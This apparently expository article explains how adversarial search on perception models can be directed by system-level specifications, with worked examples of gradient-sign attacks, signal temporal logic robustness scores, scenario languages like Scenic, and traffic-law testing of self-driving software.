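# Directing adversarial search at violations of a system's specification

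## Component errors, system failures and specifications

An adversarial example is an input constructed to make a machine-learning model err. In the best-known cases, a researcher changes the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small to notice, and a program that had labelled the photograph correctly now labels it wrongly. Many such models are parts of larger systems. The object detector in a car, for example, passes its output to software that controls the brakes, and whether a wrong output does harm depends on what the rest of the car does next. Directed adversarial search looks for the errors that do harm. It starts from a specification, which is a statement of what the whole system must or must not do that is precise enough to check. The search uses the specification to decide what to look for, where to look, or what to try first.

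In *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018) proposed prioritising adversarial examples that "significantly modify the desired semantics of the overall system". Their proposal relies on the difference between component errors and system-level violations. The machine-learning model is one component of the system, so a wrong output from it, such as a missed car, is a component error whatever the consequences. A system-level violation is a run of the whole system that breaks its specification, such as one that ends in a collision. Most attacks in the research literature look for component errors.

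### The norm-ball attack

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$, for instance a list of pixel values, and returns a label from a fixed set. Training adjusts the numbers inside the classifier, its weights, to make a quantity called the loss small. The loss $L(y, f(x))$ is a penalty that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the true label $y$. An attacker who arrives after training can turn the procedure round by holding the weights fixed and changing the input so that the loss becomes large:

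$$x^* = \arg\max_{x'} L(y, f(x')) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon$$

The attack searches for the input with the highest loss among all inputs within distance $\varepsilon$ of the original. The double bars stand for a norm, a measure of size. A common choice is the max norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel. The permitted inputs form a ball around $x$, hence the name norm-ball attack. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) puts this maximisation inside the training problem, so that training minimises the loss on the attacked inputs.

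For most networks nobody can solve the maximisation exactly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a fast approximation, the fast gradient sign method. The gradient of the loss shows, for each pixel, whether raising its value raises or lowers the loss. The attacker keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in that direction:

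$$x^* = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

A toy car detector with two pixels shows how this works. The detector computes a score $s = 2x_1 - x_2$ and outputs "car" if the score is positive. Logistic regression, a standard way to train such a detector, turns the score into a probability of $1/(1+e^{-s})$ for "car", and the loss on a picture that really shows a car is $\log(1+e^{-s})$. Suppose the picture $x = (0.5, 0.7)$ shows a car. Its score is $1.0 - 0.7 = 0.3$, so the detector is right, with a probability of 0.57 and a loss of 0.55. The gradient of the loss at this point is about $(-0.85, +0.43)$. Its signs are $(-1, +1)$, so darkening the first pixel and brightening the second increases the loss. With a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the new picture is $(0.3, 0.9)$. Its score is $0.6 - 0.9 = -0.3$, so the detector now outputs "no car", and the loss has risen to 0.85.

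Each pixel has already moved as far as the budget allows in the direction that lowers the score, so no other change within the budget would lower it further. One gradient-sign step therefore solves the maximisation exactly for a linear classifier, a result that *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) derives for logistic regression. The score can fall by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, here $0.2 \times 3 = 0.6$, so the damage grows with the number of pixels. A colour photograph of 1000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million input values. If its weights averaged 0.001 in size, a change of 0.004 per value, about one brightness level out of 256, could move the score by 7.2.

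Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that neural networks, though nonlinear, are close enough to linear for the same attack to work. One of their networks, a maxout network, misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The 89.4% is a component-level attack success rate. It is the share of examples given wrong labels, in an experiment that did not include a car, brakes or a road.

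### One definition for many attacks

Loss maximisation is one way of posing the attacker's problem. Another is to look for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, and there are variants that fix in advance which wrong label it must be. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, brought these under a single definition. Given an input $x$, the attacker must find an input $x^*$ that meets three constraints:

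- Admissibility, $x^* \in \tilde{X}$: the new input belongs to the set $\tilde{X}$ of inputs that the attacker may use.
- Distance, $D(\mu(x, x^*), \alpha)$: a function $\mu$ measures how far the new input lies from the old one, and the result respects a limit $\alpha$.
- Target behaviour, $A(x, x^*, \beta)$: the attacker has changed the model's behaviour by at least $\beta$.

The norm-ball attack is one instance of this general search problem. It admits any vector of pixel values, uses the norm as the distance with $\alpha = \varepsilon$, and defines the target behaviour as a loss of at least $\beta$. The attacker then maximises $\beta$. To find the smallest change instead, the attacker fixes a wrong label as the target behaviour and minimises $\alpha$.

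Directed search, as Dreossi and colleagues describe it in the same 2019 paper, replaces the admissibility and target-behaviour constraints. The attacker picks a scene $s^*$, described by, say, the position of a car and the brightness of the day, instead of editing pixels. A renderer $R$ turns the scene into a picture, $x^* = R(s^*)$, and only pictures produced from some scene are admissible. Quantities like these, which describe a situation and have no fixed tie to any one pixel, are semantic parameters. The target behaviour is now a violation of the specification $\varphi$ by a model $M$ of the whole system, including the classifier, when it runs in that scene, written $M(s^*) \not\models \varphi$. A wrong label alone does not count as a success.

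The distance constraint remains, but it now compares the scenes the search has found with one another, because the aim is to collect varied failures rather than the same crash many times. The search does not need an original picture to stay close to.

Replacing the small norm ball with the set of renderable scenes as the admissibility constraint changes which images the search can reach. The set of scenes is far smaller than the set of pictures, with three semantic parameters replacing 1.8 million pixel values, but no small norm ball contains it. Moving a car ten metres down the road changes many pixels by large amounts, so a norm-ball attack would never try it. The renderer, in turn, may never produce the faint noise that fools a classifier in a norm-ball attack. Finding no failures with one search is therefore weak evidence that the other would find none.

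### A brake, a road and a missed car

In 2018, Dreossi and colleagues defined the system-level problem using a system under test $S$, its environment $E$, a machine-learning component $C$ inside $S$, and a specification $\Phi$. Running $S$ together with $E$, written $S \| E$, produces a set of possible histories, and the question is whether all of them satisfy $\Phi$. Falsification is the search for a history that violates $\Phi$, without trying to prove that none exists. A counterexample consists of such a history and the input or environment that leads to it.

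The paper's example is an automatic emergency brake. A camera films the road, a neural network $C$ classifies each picture as showing an obstacle or not, and a controller applies the brakes when there is one. $S$ consists of the network and the controller, and $E$ is everything else, including the obstacle and the physics of the car. The specification $\Phi$ requires the car to always stay at least two metres from the obstacle ahead. It is written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. The loop is closed because braking changes what the camera films next. An attack on $C$ matters here only when modifying its input causes a misclassification that makes $S \| E$ violate $\Phi$.

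An example with invented numbers shows how much the second link can filter out. Suppose a car travels at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle, can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and the network misses the vehicle for one second. The car needs about 41 metres to stop with two metres to spare. If the miss begins when the vehicle is 200 metres away, the car has 175 metres left when the network recovers and stops in time. If it begins at 50 metres, the car has 25 metres left and hits the vehicle at about 15 metres per second. The component error is the same in both cases, and a norm-ball attack would count each as one success.

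Dreossi and colleagues show such a pair from a simulated brake, in which one missed car is too far away to be a hazard and another is close enough to threaten the safety distance. But failing to detect a nearby car is not always dangerous. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) examined a picture in which the network in a similar brake failed to detect a car only 4.88 metres away. The error had no effect because that brake took its distances from radar up to 30 metres and relied on the camera only beyond that range. Inspecting the picture could not have revealed that the error was harmless, because that depended on how the brake used its sensors.

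$S \| E$ also describes the older problem, an ordinary attack on a model, when $S$ is only the classifier, $E$ is the attacker, and $\Phi$ requires that the label not change. Dreossi and colleagues make this identification in their 2019 definition. Norm-ball attacks therefore have a specification too, but it is a specification of the component, which is usually not what the car's passengers care about.

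### Two choices and the word "semantic"

The designer of an adversarial search must decide what the search may change and what counts as success. Each decision has two options and is independent of the other, which gives four combinations.

| | Success: a component error | Success: a system-level violation |
|---|---|---|
| **Pixels may change** | Faint noise on a photograph turns "car" into "no car" (the norm-ball attack) | A printed pattern on a stop sign makes the car drive past the sign |
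| **Semantic parameters may change** | The detector misses a car after the scene darkens or the car moves sideways | A combination of position, brightness and speed brings the car within two metres of an obstacle |

The objective directs each search in the right-hand column. A search that counts only component errors can still be directed if the tester uses the specification to choose which inputs to search. For example, the tester can first work out the distances at which failing to detect a car could cause a crash, then try only pictures taken from those distances.

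In *SoK*, a survey of 53 papers on the security of self-driving cars, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) arrive at nearly the same two axes from computer security. They describe one gap between what an attacker can do in the world, such as adding stickers or shining a laser, and the pixel changes that attacks on models assume. A second gap lies between an error in a model and a consequence for the vehicle. For example, software that tracks objects from frame to frame may compensate for a missed detection before it affects braking. They consider the general lack of system-level evaluation an especially critical shortcoming of the field. In their own tests with stop signs, the model-level and system-level results often contradicted each other.

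The word "semantic" is confusing here because authors have used it for both axes. Sometimes it means that the changes make sense in the world (brightness, rotation, position), and sometimes that success depends on what the system does. A method can be semantic in one sense but not the other. DeepXplore, a 2017 testing tool for neural networks, alters brightness or covers part of a picture to find inputs on which several networks disagree and which activate many of their neurons. It belongs in the lower left cell. Other methods that Dreossi and colleagues list as semantic perturbations are even further from the lower right. One of them, by Athalye and colleagues, edits pixels and requires the wrong label to survive rotation, translation and 3D rendering. This makes the attack much more credible outside the laboratory, but the result is still a wrong label. Many papers on "semantic attacks"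 are of this type, so a paper's title is a poor guide to whether it tests a system at all.

### How the idea took shape

Researchers had shown that small perturbations make networks err, and in 2017 Dreossi and colleagues asked whether such errors can cause an entire cyber-physical system, one that joins computation to physical processes, to fail. They treated the question as one of falsification, a technique that engineers already used on control software, and claimed the first method for falsifying this kind of specification in closed-loop systems with machine-learning components. Because there are $256^{1000 \times 600 \times 3}$ possible colour pictures of 1000 by 600 pixels, a number with more than four million digits, they split the search between two tools. The tool for the vehicle narrowed down the pictures that the tool for the network had to try. They called misclassifications that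 leave the system safe "benign".

A year later, Dreossi and colleagues used the method as the basis for a general argument about adversarial machine learning. They wrote that "not all misclassifications are made equal", and asked researchers to search among modifications that could arise naturally in the application and to judge errors by system-level specifications. They also wanted the counterexamples to be used in training, and systems to use the confidence levels that networks produce alongside their labels. The evidence was thin, and they called their results preliminary. They tested only simulated emergency brakes, and did not compare directed search with a norm-ball attack on the same system.

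The paper presents its approach as a matter of priority and grants that arbitrary modifications are "indeed worth considering with a security mind set". A search limited to natural scenes addresses different risks from one that allows arbitrary modifications. A tester concerned with chance failures on ordinary roads has little reason to study pixel noise that no camera will ever record, but an attacker who can tamper with the camera feed is not limited to natural scenes.

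In the 2020 journal version of the same title, Seshia, Jha and Dreossi repeat the concession and add a bolder claim. They write that a semantic approach can show that pixel-level robustness is unnecessary where the adversarial inputs lead to no system-level failure, and that this saves effort on devices with limited computing power. The argument is valid, but its premise is hard to establish. To know that an error never leads to a failure, one has to rule out every environment in which it might, and falsification is not meant to do that. Dreossi and colleagues say that for the systems they study "one cannot expect to prove system correctness".

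There is also a precedent for caution. Shen and colleagues recall a 2017 paper that claimed there was no need to worry about adversarial examples in the object detectors of self-driving cars. In 2018, two other papers presented successful attacks on camera-based detectors, with demonstrations in the physical world. This weakens the claim about necessity more than the claim about priorities, which is only about where limited effort should go first and does not require proof. The tester does need $\Phi$, though, because a search that follows an incomplete specification will count real hazards as benign.

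## Writing the specification that defines a failure

The emergency brake's specification requires the car to always stay at least two metres from the obstacle, so each run either passes or fails. If the first thousand simulated runs all pass, those results don't help the search choose which situation to try next. Signal temporal logic (STL) gives each run a number that measures how close it came to failing, which can guide the search.

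The specification describes the whole system partly because a formal specification of the perception component alone is so hard to write. Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019), in their paper on *VERIFAI*, a toolkit for testing systems that contain machine learning, consider this extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. Nobody has a formula for which arrays of pixel values show a car, but a simulator can record the distance between two cars at every step.

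### From a requirement to a number

STL formulas describe signals, such as the distance $d$ or the speed $v$ over the course of a run. The smallest formula is a predicate, which compares some function of the signals with zero. "The distance is at least two metres" becomes $d - 2 \ge 0$. A short grammar builds all other formulas from predicates:

$$\varphi ::= \mu \mid \neg\varphi \mid \varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2 \mid \varphi_1\, U_{[a,b]}\, \varphi_2$$

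A formula is a predicate $\mu$, the negation of a formula, two formulas joined by "and", or two formulas joined by "until". The formula "$\varphi_1$ until $\varphi_2$" is true if $\varphi_2$ holds at some moment between $a$ and $b$ time units from now and $\varphi_1$ holds up to that moment. The remaining operators are abbreviations. "Eventually", written $F$, is an "until" whose first part is trivially true, and "always", written $G$, means "not eventually not". The brake's requirement is $G_{[0,T]}(d - 2 \ge 0)$, where $T$ is the length of the run.

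The robustness value $\rho$ measures by how much a run satisfies or violates a formula. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, give the standard rules, which compute the value of a large formula from the values of its parts:

| Formula | Meaning | Robustness value at time $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| $f(x) \ge 0$ | a predicate | $f(x(t))$ |
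| $\neg\varphi$ | not $\varphi$ | $-\rho(\varphi, t)$ |
| $\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2$ | both | $\min(\rho(\varphi_1, t), \rho(\varphi_2, t))$ |
| $\varphi_1 \vee \varphi_2$ | at least one | $\max(\rho(\varphi_1, t), \rho(\varphi_2, t))$ |
| $G_{[a,b]}\varphi$ | always | the minimum of $\rho(\varphi, t')$ for $t'$ from $t+a$ to $t+b$ |
| $F_{[a,b]}\varphi$ | eventually | the maximum of $\rho(\varphi, t')$ for $t'$ from $t+a$ to $t+b$ |

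A positive value means that the run satisfies the formula and a negative value means that it violates it. Zero leaves the matter open.

Suppose a simulator records distances of 12, 7, 3, 1.5 and 4 metres at five successive steps. The predicate $d - 2 \ge 0$ has the values 10, 5, 1, −0.5 and 2. "Always" takes the smallest value, so the run scores −0.5, meaning the car was half a metre too close at its closest point. "Eventually" would take the largest and score 10. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) describes "always" as, in effect, a long "and" along the time axis. The tester chooses the threshold. In their 2017 paper, Dreossi and colleagues used five metres for a similar brake, and with that limit the same run scores −3.5.

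Falsification now becomes a minimisation problem, an idea that *Constrained Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification and Application to Conjunctive Synthesis* (2020) traces to Fainekos and Pappas in 2009. If the speed must stay below 120 km/h, runs that peak at 80 and 115 km/h both pass, but they score 40 and 5, and the search continues from the second. It stops when a run scores below zero. Several kinds of algorithm can run this search without access to the system's internals.

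The score depends only on what the simulator recorded. If the simulator had recorded only every second step of the example, the trace would have been 12, 3 and 4 metres, the score would have been +1, and the search would have missed the violation.

### What minimum and maximum hide

A car that comes within 1.5 metres for one step scores −0.5, and so does a car that follows at 1.5 metres for the whole run, because the minimum reflects only the worst step. In a passing run, too, a change to the scene can make four out of five steps more dangerous without changing the score if it doesn't affect the worst step. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019) treats this reliance on a single step as the main weakness of the standard value and replaces the minimum with averages. It first rescales every signal to run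 from −1 to 1. For an "always" formula that a run violates, it then averages the violations over all steps, counting the safe steps as zero.

If distances run from 0 to 20 metres, Mehdipour and colleagues' predicate value for the two-metre rule is $(d-2)/20$. The brief approach to 1.5 metres now scores −0.005 and the constant 1.5 metres scores −0.025, so the averaged score separates them. But a run with four safe steps and one step at zero metres, which is a crash, scores −0.02, a milder violation than constantly following at 1.5 metres. Mehdipour and colleagues designed the averaged score for steering a system towards its requirements, where it is better to satisfy them by a wider margin and for longer. A tester who wants to find the worst single moment has reason to keep using the minimum.

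There is a second repair, which is to smooth the minimum so that methods based on gradients can use it. For two values $r_1$ and $r_2$, the usual formula, which Mehdipour and colleagues also give, comes to

$$\min(r_1, r_2) \approx -\frac{\ln\left(e^{-k r_1} + e^{-k r_2}\right)}{k}$$

Each further value adds a term inside the logarithm, and the approximation improves as the constant $k$ grows. With $k = 1$ and five steps, each at a distance of 2.3 metres, the exact value is +0.3 but the smoothed value is −1.31, so a search using the smoothed value would report a violation that never happened. With $k = 10$, the smoothed value is +0.14. The exact value should decide whether a run has failed, even if a different value guides the search.

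Units cause a different kind of trouble. Zhang and colleagues consider the rule that whenever a car's engine turns at more than 4000 revolutions per minute (rpm), its speed must be above 20 km/h. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so the value at each moment is

$$\max(4000 - \text{rpm},\; \text{speed} - 20)$$

At 3000 rpm and 60 km/h, this value is the larger of 1000 and 40. Slowing the car to 30 km/h brings it closer to breaking the rule, but the value stays at 1000 because the engine term is much larger. Measuring engine speed in revolutions per hour would raise the value to 60,000. If the tester instead divides each term by the range of the quantity it measures, say 6000 rpm and 200 km/h, the terms become 0.17 and 0.20. Slowing the car then lowers the value from 0.20 to 0.17, so the search can detect the effect.

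Dividing a predicate by a positive number never changes its sign, so scaling doesn't change which runs fail. But it does set how much engine speed counts relative to road speed, which the requirement doesn't specify. Zhang and colleagues avoid this choice by searching on one part of the formula at a time, favouring the part whose value has fallen most relative to its own earlier values. They report that changing the units then makes almost no difference.

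According to Zhang and colleagues, most industrial requirements have an if-then form, in which a trigger must be followed by a response. A run in which the trigger never occurs satisfies such a rule automatically. The run's positive score then measures only how far the trigger was from occurring, so it isn't evidence that the response works.

### The car that never moves

If the two-metre rule is the whole specification, an engineer can eliminate every failure by programming the car never to move. A car parked 200 metres from the nearest obstacle scores +198, higher than almost any car that drives. The specification must therefore also require progress, for example with $F_{[0,60]}(p - 500 \ge 0)$, which is satisfied if the car covers 500 metres within a minute. Joining the two rules with "and" gives the parked car a score of −500. However, the combined specification also fails a car that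 is correctly waiting at a long red light.

The difficulty is to say when a stop is unjustified, and Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Too Afraid to Drive*, built a testing tool around that question. They looked at planners, the hand-written software that decides whether a self-driving car cruises, stops or changes lane. Their attacker may only place ordinary objects in the surroundings, such as cardboard boxes or parked bicycles. The rule under test is that if it is safe to drive, the car does not stop. Since no formula for "safe to drive" exists, they drew up conditions under which nothing in the scene gives a reason to stop:

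- Static objects lie entirely outside the lanes the car plans to use.
- Other vehicles follow behind, or have no bearing on the car's path.
- Pedestrians stay off the road and show no intention of entering it.

If a planner stops although every object meets its condition, the tool reports a violation.

In one violation, Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, stopped the car permanently in front of an empty lane. Its planner keeps a margin of 0.4 metres from any static object, even one outside the lane. A narrow urban lane is 2.7 metres wide, so two boxes just outside its edges leave $2.7 - 2 \times 0.4 = 1.9$ metres. The car is 2.11 metres wide in the planner's settings, so the planner treats the lane as blocked. This run could score well on the two-metre rule for as long as it lasts.

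The example also shows why a logical formula may not be enough to guide a search. "Stop" is either true or false, and the planner's output doesn't indicate when a stop is near. Wan and colleagues instead guided their search using the comparisons in the planner's code. With the boxes 0.3 metres outside the lane, the free width exceeds the car's width by 0.39 metres. As the boxes move to the lane's edge, this margin falls smoothly to −0.21 metres, so a search can move towards a stop by reducing it.

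Researchers found nine vulnerabilities in three planners from two open-source self-driving systems. Seven could stop the car permanently, one could keep it from its destination in another way, and one caused an emergency stop. A specification with only a collision rule would have missed all nine. The researchers' manual check found no false alarms, but that result depends on their conditions for an unjustified stop, which they based on common driving norms and kept conservative.

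### Violations that no driver could avoid

A specification can also be too strict. Suppose a search may place a pedestrian anywhere, and the car travels at 50 km/h. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 12 metres to stop. A pedestrian who steps out five metres ahead produces a violation with a very low robustness value, so a search that minimises this value favours such scenes. These scenes give no information about the detector or the controller, because no driver could have stopped in time.

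The usual cure is to make the requirement conditional. The car in the earlier braking example, at 90 km/h, needs a gap of about 41 metres, so the tester can write

$$(g \ge 41) \rightarrow G_{[0,T]}(d - 2 \ge 0)$$

where $g$ is the gap in metres when the obstacle first comes into view. If the obstacle appears at 10 metres, the condition fails by 31 metres and the whole formula scores at least +31. The search then has a reason to move the obstacle away until a collision would be the car's own doing.

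The condition for counting a crash as a failure must not depend on the car's own mistakes. If the tester computes the required gap from the car's actual speed, a car that speeds into a blind bend needs a longer gap than the bend allows, so the crash doesn't count as a failure. Checking only whether the car could have avoided the crash at the last moment is therefore too lenient, because blame also depends on the car's earlier choices. A fairer formula would compute the gap from the speed at which a careful driver would have approached the bend.

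Sometimes rules conflict. For example, a van is parked in the only lane going a car's way, next to a solid line that the car may not cross. Waiting behind the van breaks the progress rule, and passing it breaks the line rule. If the specification requires both rules, every manoeuvre is a failure. An ordered rule set avoids this by ranking the rules and comparing two manoeuvres on the highest-ranked rule where they differ. With collisions ranked first, progress second and the line third, passing the van is the better choice and only waiting counts as a failure. Ranking the line above progress reverses the result, so the order has to be justified. If the rules had numerical weights instead, enough minor infractions could outweigh a collision.

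Censi and colleagues proposed ordered sets of this kind in 2019 and called them rulebooks. Traffic law is an obvious source of rules to put in them.

### Traffic law as a specification

*LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) translated Chinese traffic regulations into a language based on STL and used the formulas to steer the testing of Apollo. The formulas are written from the driver's point of view, with variables such as the colour of the traffic light ahead or whether a pedestrian with right of way is in front of the car, so one formula works at every junction on every map. Of 60 relevant rules, 57 could be expressed and 24 could be tested. Most of the untested rules needed something the simulator lacked, such as railway tracks. A few were too vague to formalise, including a duty to obey the instructions of ferry staff.

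The method uses fuzzing, or running a program on large numbers of generated inputs. It first splits each law into the ways of breaking it. A rule such as "in rain or fog, always drive slowly" yields two targets, driving fast in rain and driving fast in fog. The search pursues each separately, so it keeps looking for one after finding the other. For each target, it raises the robustness value of the violation, which corresponds to lowering that of the law. If the limit is 80 km/h and the car reaches 85, the law's value is −5 and the violation's is +5.

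Apollo broke 14 of the 24 laws, and 173 of the generated test cases also contained an accident. The simulator gave Apollo the true positions of surrounding objects, so none of these failures came from object-detection errors. The formulas probably contributed more to the result than the guided search did. Of the 82 ways to break the testable laws, the guided search found 16 to 25 on average per batch of 420 tests, depending on the scenario and the version of Apollo. Randomly generated scenes, judged by the same formulas, exposed 15 to 24.

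The translation also changed the law. Article 38 of the regulations allows vehicles to pass on a green light, but the formula requires a car near the stop line to be moving within two time steps if nobody ahead has priority. A car that hesitates at a green light therefore breaks the formula but not the wording of the article, and Sun and colleagues count this hesitation as a violation under the heading of inefficiency. They acknowledge that they had to settle what the law leaves vague, and users can change the numbers. Even so, "14 laws violated" means that 14 formulas were violated, some of which contain a progress rule that the legislator did not write.

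Their rule for yellow lights can also be impossible to follow. It requires a car that is within 3.5 distance units of the stop line, but has not yet reached it, to come almost to a standstill within three time steps, whatever its speed. If the units are metres, a car travelling at 50 km/h that is three metres from the line when the light changes cannot stop before reaching it, but the rule still counts driving on as a violation.

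### Requirements translated by machine

Writing formulas by hand takes time and training, so researchers have tried to automate it. Early translators matched sentences to fixed grammars and patterns. Language models are now the most common approach, according to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026). Small slips matter here more than in ordinary translation. The requirement that an aircraft be above 10,000 feet at 200 knots or more at some point within half an hour should become

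$$F_{[0,1800]}(\text{altitude} > 3048 \,\wedge\, \text{speed} \ge 102.89)$$

in seconds, metres and metres per second. A translator that writes 30 in place of 1800 has produced a valid formula that almost every flight will violate.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, measured how often models get such formulas right. They trained a small language model to hand unit conversions and other arithmetic to separate tools, and compared it with much larger general models. On DeepSTL, an older benchmark of sentences generated from a grammar, a variant of their model without those tools produced 81% of formulas correctly, against 66% for Claude Opus 4.7. Their own benchmark, STL-Bench, is harder, with physical units and realistic signals:

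| Model | English requirements, exact match | English requirements, human judgement | Hand-written requirements, formula accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonSTL | 51% | 53% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% | 53% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 31% | 50% | 51% |

Exact matching penalised the general models for harmless differences, such as using a different name for a signal. When people judged the formulas by meaning, the three models scored about the same on a sample of 100 requirements, which is too small to distinguish 50% from 53%. Each model got roughly half of the formulas wrong.

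Automatic checks catch few of these mistakes. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) tests translation into linear temporal logic, a related language without real-valued signals. Of the formulas its system produced, 93.7% were grammatical, and 86.2% passed all the automatic checks, which also required that a formula be nontrivial and that some run could satisfy it. Only 27.8% had the same meaning as the reference formula, so at least 58% of all outputs passed every check but had a different meaning.

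An error that makes the formula too loose is harder to notice than one that makes it too strict, because a directed search then finds no counterexamples, just as it would for a safe system. A formula that is too strict produces false counterexamples, which an engineer will notice when watching the run.

### A checklist of known runs

A tester can find many of these faults before the search starts, by collecting a few runs whose verdict nobody disputes and computing their robustness values. For the emergency brake, the checks would be:

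1. Score an ordinary good drive. A negative value points to a formula that is too strict or to a wrong unit.
2. Score a crash and a brief approach to 1.5 metres. Both must be negative, and the crash should be lower.
3. Score a car parked on an open road. It must fail.
4. Score a car waiting at a red light. It must pass.
5. Score the pedestrian who steps out five metres ahead. The run must not count as a failure. Then score a crash that the car caused by speeding, and make sure that the feasibility condition does not excuse it.
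6. Score a run in which no obstacle appears. It will pass, so record it as a run that left the brake untested.
7. Change the units, then record the same runs at twice as many steps. No sign should change, and a new ranking of the runs means that the scaling needs work.
8. Delete one clause of the specification at a time. If no bad run turns positive, the collection has no run that tests that clause.

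## Choosing what the search may change

The specification determines which runs count as failures, but the tester must also decide which situations the search may create. This choice is the admissibility constraint in the general definition of an attack. If the search can vary only the cars' positions, it will never reveal that the detector fails in fog.

### From pixel values to prompts

The main options range from raw pixel values to written descriptions of a scene. They differ in how many values the search has to set and in whether it can use gradients. Without gradients, the search has to rely on trial runs, which is practical for three values but not for 1.8 million.

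| What the search varies | Gradients | Typical number of values | How an invalid input shows itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels in a norm ball | Yes, through the model | 1.8 million for a colour picture of 1000 by 600 pixels | Hardly at all if the ball is small; in a large ball, the object itself may change |
| A printed patch | Yes, through the model and an approximation of printing and viewing | 7,500 for a pattern of 50 by 50 colour dots | The patch stops working once it is on paper |
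| Semantic parameters of a simulated scene | Usually not | Three to a few dozen | Cars overlap or face sideways, which a program can check |
| Parameters of a differentiable renderer | Yes, through the model and the renderer | A few, or thousands if the shapes of objects may change | Objects look deformed or the lighting is impossible |
| Latent variables or prompts of a generative model | For latent variables, yes, with access to the model's weights; words have to be swapped one by one | Often hundreds of latent variables, or a few words | The picture looks real but shows something else |

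Pixel attacks and printed patches assume different access to the system. *The Attack Generator* (Assion, Schlicht and colleagues, 2019) separates attackers who feed digital values directly into a model from those who must place an object in front of the camera. It also notes that some attackers can alter only a limited area of the picture. A pixel attack assumes digital access because each value has to reach the model exactly as the attacker computed it. The printer, daylight and lens all alter a printed pattern before it reaches the model. The attack fails on the road if the pattern relies on colours the printer cannot mix or works only when the camera faces it squarely.

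### Between a scene and its picture

Seshia and colleagues relate parameters to pictures with two maps. The abstraction map turns a picture into a short list of numbers, which in their example are the brightness, the car's sideways position and its distance along the road. The concretisation map $\gamma$ works like a renderer, turning a list $a$ into a picture $\gamma(a)$ for the neural network to classify.

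With 20 possible values each, the three parameters give 8,000 scenes, few enough to render them all. Ten such parameters would give about ten trillion scenes, so a tester cannot include every parameter that might matter.

Abstraction also discards information. Many pictures show a car 30 metres ahead at a given brightness, because the road may be wet or dry and the car red or grey. The map $\gamma$ returns one of them. The network may fail on that picture because of something the list does not mention, or succeed on it and still fail on another picture with the same list.

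Holding one parameter fixed can make a search miss a failure. Dreossi and colleagues used the VERIFAI toolkit to simulate a car that had to steer around a broken-down vehicle and some traffic cones. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car began to change lanes when they were less than 15 metres away. The search could vary the positions and orientations of all objects, the test car's speed and reaction time, and the colour of the broken-down vehicle. It found that the network did not detect the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed. If the testers had fixed the colour at grey, the search could not have found this failure.

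### A scene written as a program

Listing parameters and their ranges is not enough to describe traffic. If a program placed twelve cars uniformly at random, many would face sideways or overlap. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Scenic*, developed a language for describing which scenes are possible and how likely each one is. The short program below, adapted from one of their examples, describes a badly parked car:

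```
ego = Car
spot = OrientedPoint on visible curb
tilt = Uniform(-1, 1) * Range(10, 20) deg
parked = Car left of spot by Range(0.3, 0.7),
    facing tilt relative to roadDirection
require (distance from ego to parked) < 30
```

The first line creates the car that carries the camera. Since the line gives no position, Scenic places the car at a random point on the road, facing along the road. The second line picks a random visible point on the kerb. In the third, `Uniform` picks −1 or 1 with equal probability, and `Range` picks an angle between 10 and 20 degrees, so the parked car is askew in one direction or the other. The next two lines place it at that angle, between 0.3 and 0.7 metres from the kerb. Apart from the choice of car models, each scene takes only about six random numbers.

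The last line is a hard constraint, which every scene must satisfy. By default, Scenic also requires objects to lie inside the simulated area, not overlap, and be visible from the camera car. A soft constraint, such as `require[0.5]`, must hold with at least the stated probability. For scenes that develop over time, `require always` and `require eventually` apply a condition to the whole run, much like the "always" and "eventually" of STL. Scenic discards any run that violates such a condition and samples another.

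Unlike the specification, these constraints determine which situations the car may face, so one that is too tight can keep the search from finding a failure. For example, the visibility default excludes a cyclist who starts outside the camera's view and rides into it from a side street. Scenic lets the tester turn this default off for individual objects.

A program can describe anything from "a car somewhere on the road" to one exact scene, and a tester can start with either a broad description or an exact one. Dreossi and colleagues used Scenic to recreate a 2017 accident in Tempe, Arizona. A self-driving car was going straight through a junction when a driver turning left hit it. Two lanes of stopped traffic had hidden the cars from each other. The testers varied the starting positions to find how early a warning from the junction would have to reach the self-driving car for it to reliably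 avoid the crash.

### Following the gradient through a renderer

An ordinary simulator outputs a picture but no derivatives. A differentiable renderer also calculates how each pixel would respond to a small change in each scene parameter. Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering*, used such renderers to turn existing pixel attacks into attacks on scenes. If $\theta$ is the list of scene parameters and $R(\theta) = x$ the picture, the chain rule gives the gradient of the loss for the scene:

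$$\nabla_\theta L = \left(\frac{\partial R}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\top} \nabla_x L$$

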